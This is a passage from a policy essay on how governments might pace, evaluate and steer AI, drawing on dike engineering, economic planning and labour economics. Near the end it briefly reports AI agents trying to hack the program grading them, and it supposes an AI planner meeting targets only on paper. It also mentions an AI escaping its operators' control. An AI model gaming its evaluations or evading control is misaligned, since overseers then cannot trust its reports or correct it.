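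Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, go further, arguing that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. They expect rival states to match the leaders within months. A government determined to stop the spread would have to restrict open models, then online access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience through measures that help no matter who built the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power companies find flaws in their software.

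Their claim about the bottleneck is too strong for the training of new models, since very few companies can make the chips, but it is fair for existing capabilities. They admit that resilience also has a weakness, because it needs many agencies to cooperate and the American government has done little about it so far.

### How much time there would be

The Dutch took 31 years to get from the 1901 draft law to a closed dam, and Lorentz's committee spent eight of those years studying tides. South Korea ended its heavy industry drive in 1979, before most of the gains had appeared.

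AI companies work on a scale of months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in March 2026 the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) completed, unaided, 23% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. By October the figure was 46%. The odds of success nearly tripled in those seven months, and if they kept rising at that rate, the share would reach about 71% by May 2027 and 87% by December 2027. This extrapolation only illustrates the pace, because the remaining tasks may be harder.

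The agents' abilities are also uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running finished models. In September OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up or pause a system. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

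METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic from August to October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis of the tests, and falls to 1.4 times with other companies' models included. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

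Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR judged the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models to be low. It also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Brazil's computer policy had a similar mismatch in speed, because a computer five years behind was nearly worthless. Brazilians could measure their lag by looking up American prices, but governments trying to steer the most advanced AI have no one ahead of them to compare themselves with.

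### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the time for decisions could become much shorter still. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year.
2. The same AI performance becomes about ten times cheaper to run each year, and the hardware available to run it grows about 2.5-fold. Together these allow 25 times as much AI work each year.
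3. Suppose AI's research effort one day equals that of all human researchers. A year later, total effort would be about 26 units instead of 2.
4. Technology would then advance by about a century's worth in less than ten years.
5. People and institutions would not speed up to match.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates how AI could speed up technological change by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into a decade. The Cuban missile crisis would then last 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. At that pace, a study as long as Lorentz's eight years of work on tides would span 80 years of ordinary technological change.

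The argument is weakest at the step from research effort to technology. If experiments that AI can't speed up take a tenth of research time, progress can be at most ten times as fast, however much thinking AI does. If they take 30%, the limit is about 3.3 times. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that mathematics and computer science would move fastest and drug development more slowly. Even a threefold acceleration would fit more than 90 years of change into the 31 years the Dutch took to close the Zuiderzee.

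### The reply that adoption stays slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI's effects will unfold over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate inventing AI methods from making products and from the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Each stage has its own speed limits. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan compares AI to the electrification of factories. Owners saw little gain from electric motors for decades, until they redesigned their buildings and work around the motors.

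Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI does most of its good and harm when people use it, so governments can act at many points after a model exists. They also warn that access to AI is not the same as use. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) reports that almost a year after ChatGPT's slower "thinking" models were released, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day, although a later redesign raised that figure dramatically. The share of doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

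More recent observers still see a gap between what AI can do and what it has changed. Lambert calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life" (*When will average people feel AI's impact?*, 2026). The historian Lee Vinsel finds the adoption of generative AI unremarkable (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026).

The sceptics also doubt that AI can yet run research by itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check and its progress on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents write AI research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. This is a reason for caution about OpenAI's percentages, but results like these become outdated quickly.

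Slow adoption is a good reason to expect slow change in hospitals, schools and offices, but it is a weaker guide to AI research and deliberate attacks. Developers at AI companies are also the users, so a new model can speed up their research immediately. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adapt.

They have also shifted their emphasis. In September 2025 they wrote that the field was nowhere close to AI improving itself, and admitted that if this happened, their thesis would be more likely to be wrong. By July 2026 Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, was defending the framework "unless and until" there is a break of that kind. He took the possibility seriously but did not think that any one milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

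MacAskill and Moorhouse see slow institutional change as a danger, because decisions will lag behind events. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that institutions change slowly but see this partly as protection, because a new capability has to pass through those institutions before it changes much. Who is right depends on the harm, since slow adoption by employers limits the damage from a bad automated hiring system but doesn't stop an attacker from using AI in a cyberattack.

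Governments could also slow adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that learns about a technology's dangers by using it. They find that gradual adoption is best, and that faster technical progress is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power.

### What forecasters got wrong

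Most forecasts of AI's abilities have been too low. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, said 2.3%, and AI experts said 8.6%. Two companies' systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of later forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts were closer but still underestimated progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

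Forecasts of AI's social effects have been less accurate than forecasts of its technical progress. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote an essay predicting the next five years. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say its predictions about society mostly got the direction of change wrong, as Kokotajlo conceded. They add that AI has not manipulated elections as many people feared, and that most observers did not foresee the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users. American unemployment was still below 5% in 2026, despite predictions of mass office layoffs.

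France and the TVA built too many power stations because their forecasts of demand were too high. An AI regulator who relies on forecasts is more likely to err by acting too late. Rules that take effect once a model has a certain ability avoid part of this problem because nobody has to predict when that will happen, but someone has to be able to measure the ability in time.

### Reversal, rivals and expertise

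A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within a day, which makes AI easier to reverse than a dam or a reactor. The company loses this ability once it publishes the model's weights, because users keep their copies, as they did with PGP. Reversal also becomes harder as other people build on the technology. If banks and hospitals all rely on the same two or three models, one hidden flaw could affect them all at once, as the pipe design did in EDF's reactors.

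The United States hoped to keep nuclear weapons to itself, but its monopoly lasted only four years. Vermeer thinks a monopoly on advanced AI may be just as unrealistic.

AI differs from nuclear weapons in two ways that make restraint harder. States built the bomb and had little reason to sell it, whereas companies sell AI to millions of customers, so limits cost them revenue. Instruments around the world can detect a nuclear test, but a dangerous training run looks from outside like ordinary work in a data centre. A government that wanted to study AI for as long as the Dutch studied tides would have to consider what its rivals would do in the meantime.

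As with gene splicing, many of the people warning about AI also build it. But most of the biologists depended on government grants, while leading AI researchers mostly work for companies that have much to gain from continuing. Vermeer concludes that a pause is unlikely to succeed without wider agreement on the risks, though a serious accident might change that.

Independent experts are scarce too. The Dutch government appointed Lorentz, a physicist with no stake in the dam, to study the tides. METR, by contrast, saw and published only what Anthropic agreed to. Outside experts would need a legal right of access to play the same role for AI.

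### A dike calculation for AI

Van Dantzig set the height of a dike by comparing the cost of the next metre with the flood damage it would prevent. In principle the same method could show how much to spend on making AI safer, or how long to delay it. Each of his inputs needs a substitute:

| Van Dantzig's input | His source | Possible substitute for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | About fifty years of tide records | Counts of smaller incidents, and expert estimates |
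| How fast each extra metre lowers that chance | The same records | Experiments that compare a model with and without a safeguard |
| Value at risk | Goods behind the dike, doubled to allow for deaths | Number of people times the value placed on preventing one death |
| Cost of each extra metre | Engineers' estimates | Spending on safety, or income lost through delay |
| Discount rate | Interest less economic growth | None that is reliable, because AI may change both |

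The economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates an answer in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* If preventing one death is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than American output per head in a year. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year could be justified even without counting the benefits to future generations, but the result depends on how well the spending works.

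Van Dantzig's best increase in dike height, 2.1 m, depended more on how quickly extra height reduces the chance of a flood than on the chance itself. A hundredfold error in the chance would have changed the best increase by about 1.8 m. If the rate at which height reduces the chance had been a tenth of what he measured, the best increase would have been about 12 m. If the rate had been less than 1/235 of what he measured, the best increase would have been zero, and moving people out of the polder would have been the only useful precaution.

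Nobody knows how quickly the benefit of further spending on AI safeguards declines, but experiments could help estimate this for particular dangers. Researchers can ask expert testers to try to misuse two versions of the same model, one with a safeguard and one without, and measure how much less often they succeed with the safeguard. Repeating the experiment with more expensive safeguards would show how quickly the added benefit declines.

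Counts of AI incidents are a poorer guide to catastrophic risk than tide records were to flood risk. Small and large floods both come from storms and tides, so van Dantzig could estimate the risk of large floods from records of smaller ones. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice and an AI system that escapes its operators' control may have little in common, so counting the first kind of incident may not help estimate the risk of the second.

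Two other problems have no clear solution. If AI made the economy grow faster than the interest rate, van Dantzig's total for all future losses would become infinite and the formula would give no answer. One could instead count only losses to people alive today, as Jones does in his most cautious version, but that is an ethical choice. A limit on one AI company may also lead its rivals to speed up, whereas the sea doesn't react to dikes.

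### Steering AI towards workers

Some economists want to change the direction of AI more than its speed. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology raises most people's wages only when it gives workers new tasks or makes them more productive, and that whoever controls investment decides how often this happens. They want governments to encourage AI that, for example, helps a nurse do some of a doctor's work, and to discourage AI that only replaces people.

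Taxes are one reason companies might replace workers too often. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimate that the United States taxes labour at more than 25% and software and equipment at about 5%. Suppose a job pays $40,000 and taxes add 25%, so the worker costs the employer $50,000. Software that does the same job costs $46,000, or $48,300 with a 5% tax. The employer saves $1,700 by replacing the worker, even though the software costs $6,000 more than the worker before taxes. Economists call such inventions "so-so" technologies because they displace workers without raising productivity much.

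Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz conclude in the working paper *Steering Technological Progress* that favouring inventions that help workers is most useful when governments have no efficient way to redistribute income. As technology makes labour less valuable, this steering becomes more useful at first, but past a certain point its benefit declines and governments should rely more on redistribution. Transformative AI may well push economies past that point, because protecting jobs becomes expensive when machines do most work better. Steering towards workers would then help mainly during the transition.

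The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, opposes steering AI in *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* because people can foresee so little about a new technology. Theodore Maiman, who built the first laser, was still looking for uses for it in 1964. To identify a so-so technology, officials would have to predict whether it would replace workers or help them, how it would affect hiring at the company using it and at that company's suppliers, and which later inventions would build on it.

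EIG's main example is the mechanical telephone switch, which put many American women who worked as operators out of work. Those who found new jobs tended to earn less, but young women who started work later found jobs in other industries. The switches also led to the digital ones that modern networks use, so EIG thinks it was right not to stop them and would have helped the operators instead. It also worries that the largest AI companies, which know more than their regulators, would end up writing the rules.

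These objections are strong against an agency that approves or blocks inventions one at a time, but they don't apply to equal taxes on labour and software, which require no forecast. Steering can sometimes work without detailed knowledge. Germany subsidised solar power without knowing which panels would succeed, and it could judge progress by their price. But there is no comparable measure of whether a technology is good for workers, and a tool that helps a beginner this year may replace the beginner two years later.

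History also supports broader policies. Carlota Perez (2024), in Project Syndicate, says governments in the 1930s began to shape the mass-production economy through new institutions, which helped produce the welfare state and the postwar boom. Frazier (2025), in *Lessons From 1955*, recommends a congressional report on automation from that year, which did not try to change the direction of technology. The report called for a growing economy, better retraining, and companies to take responsibility for the harm to workers whose jobs they automated. It shows what these policies were meant to do more than whether they worked, since the long boom that followed would have made any retraining policy look successful.

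### Could AI make planning work?

In the 1960s the Polish economist Oskar Lange argued that computers could replace the market, which he called "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". The arithmetic is no longer an obstacle. The best Soviet computer of Lange's time would have taken about 21,000 years to solve the balances for a million goods, while a hundred Nvidia H100 chips at full speed would take about two minutes.

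Hayek objected that much useful knowledge never reaches a central planner. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) think AI weakens this objection in two ways. AI can turn a worker's know-how into data, and it lets a central office use far more data than managers could. For instance, a driver may know which warehouses are slow to unload, and software that tracks every lorry can learn the same thing. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect control to become more centralised as a result. The Chinese economists Binbin Wang and Xiaoyan Li (2017) went further and proposed a "plan-oriented market economy" built on big data and online platforms.

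Others think more data would not solve the problems of central planning. In *On the Feasibility of Technosocialism* (2023), Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela argue that people create economic knowledge by trading and competing, so a planner who abolished markets would have much less to learn from. In *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde argues that without a market, people have little reason to reveal what they know or to discover anything new. Frey adds that Soviet planners had no benchmark for judging a factory when technology was uncertain.

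Soviet experience suggests that both sides are partly right. Soviet computers worked well where sensors supplied the data, and cheap cameras and capable software make that kind of measurement possible in much more of the economy. But a manager with a reason to understate capacity could also use AI to make a false report more convincing.

An AI system that replaced the manager would not be working for a bonus, but if its developers trained it to meet a target, it might still find ways to meet it only on paper. Some AI agents have already tried to hack the program grading them. Planning by AI would therefore depend on solving the alignment problem first. Leaders would also still choose the aims, and Soviet leaders kept changing the plan.

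Large companies come closest to a real test of economic planning by computer. Amazon and Walmart already use computers to plan the movement of millions of products, and AI will probably let them plan more. They can do so partly because they buy and sell at prices set outside the company, and because customers can leave. No country has tried to use AI to run its economy without those two checks.
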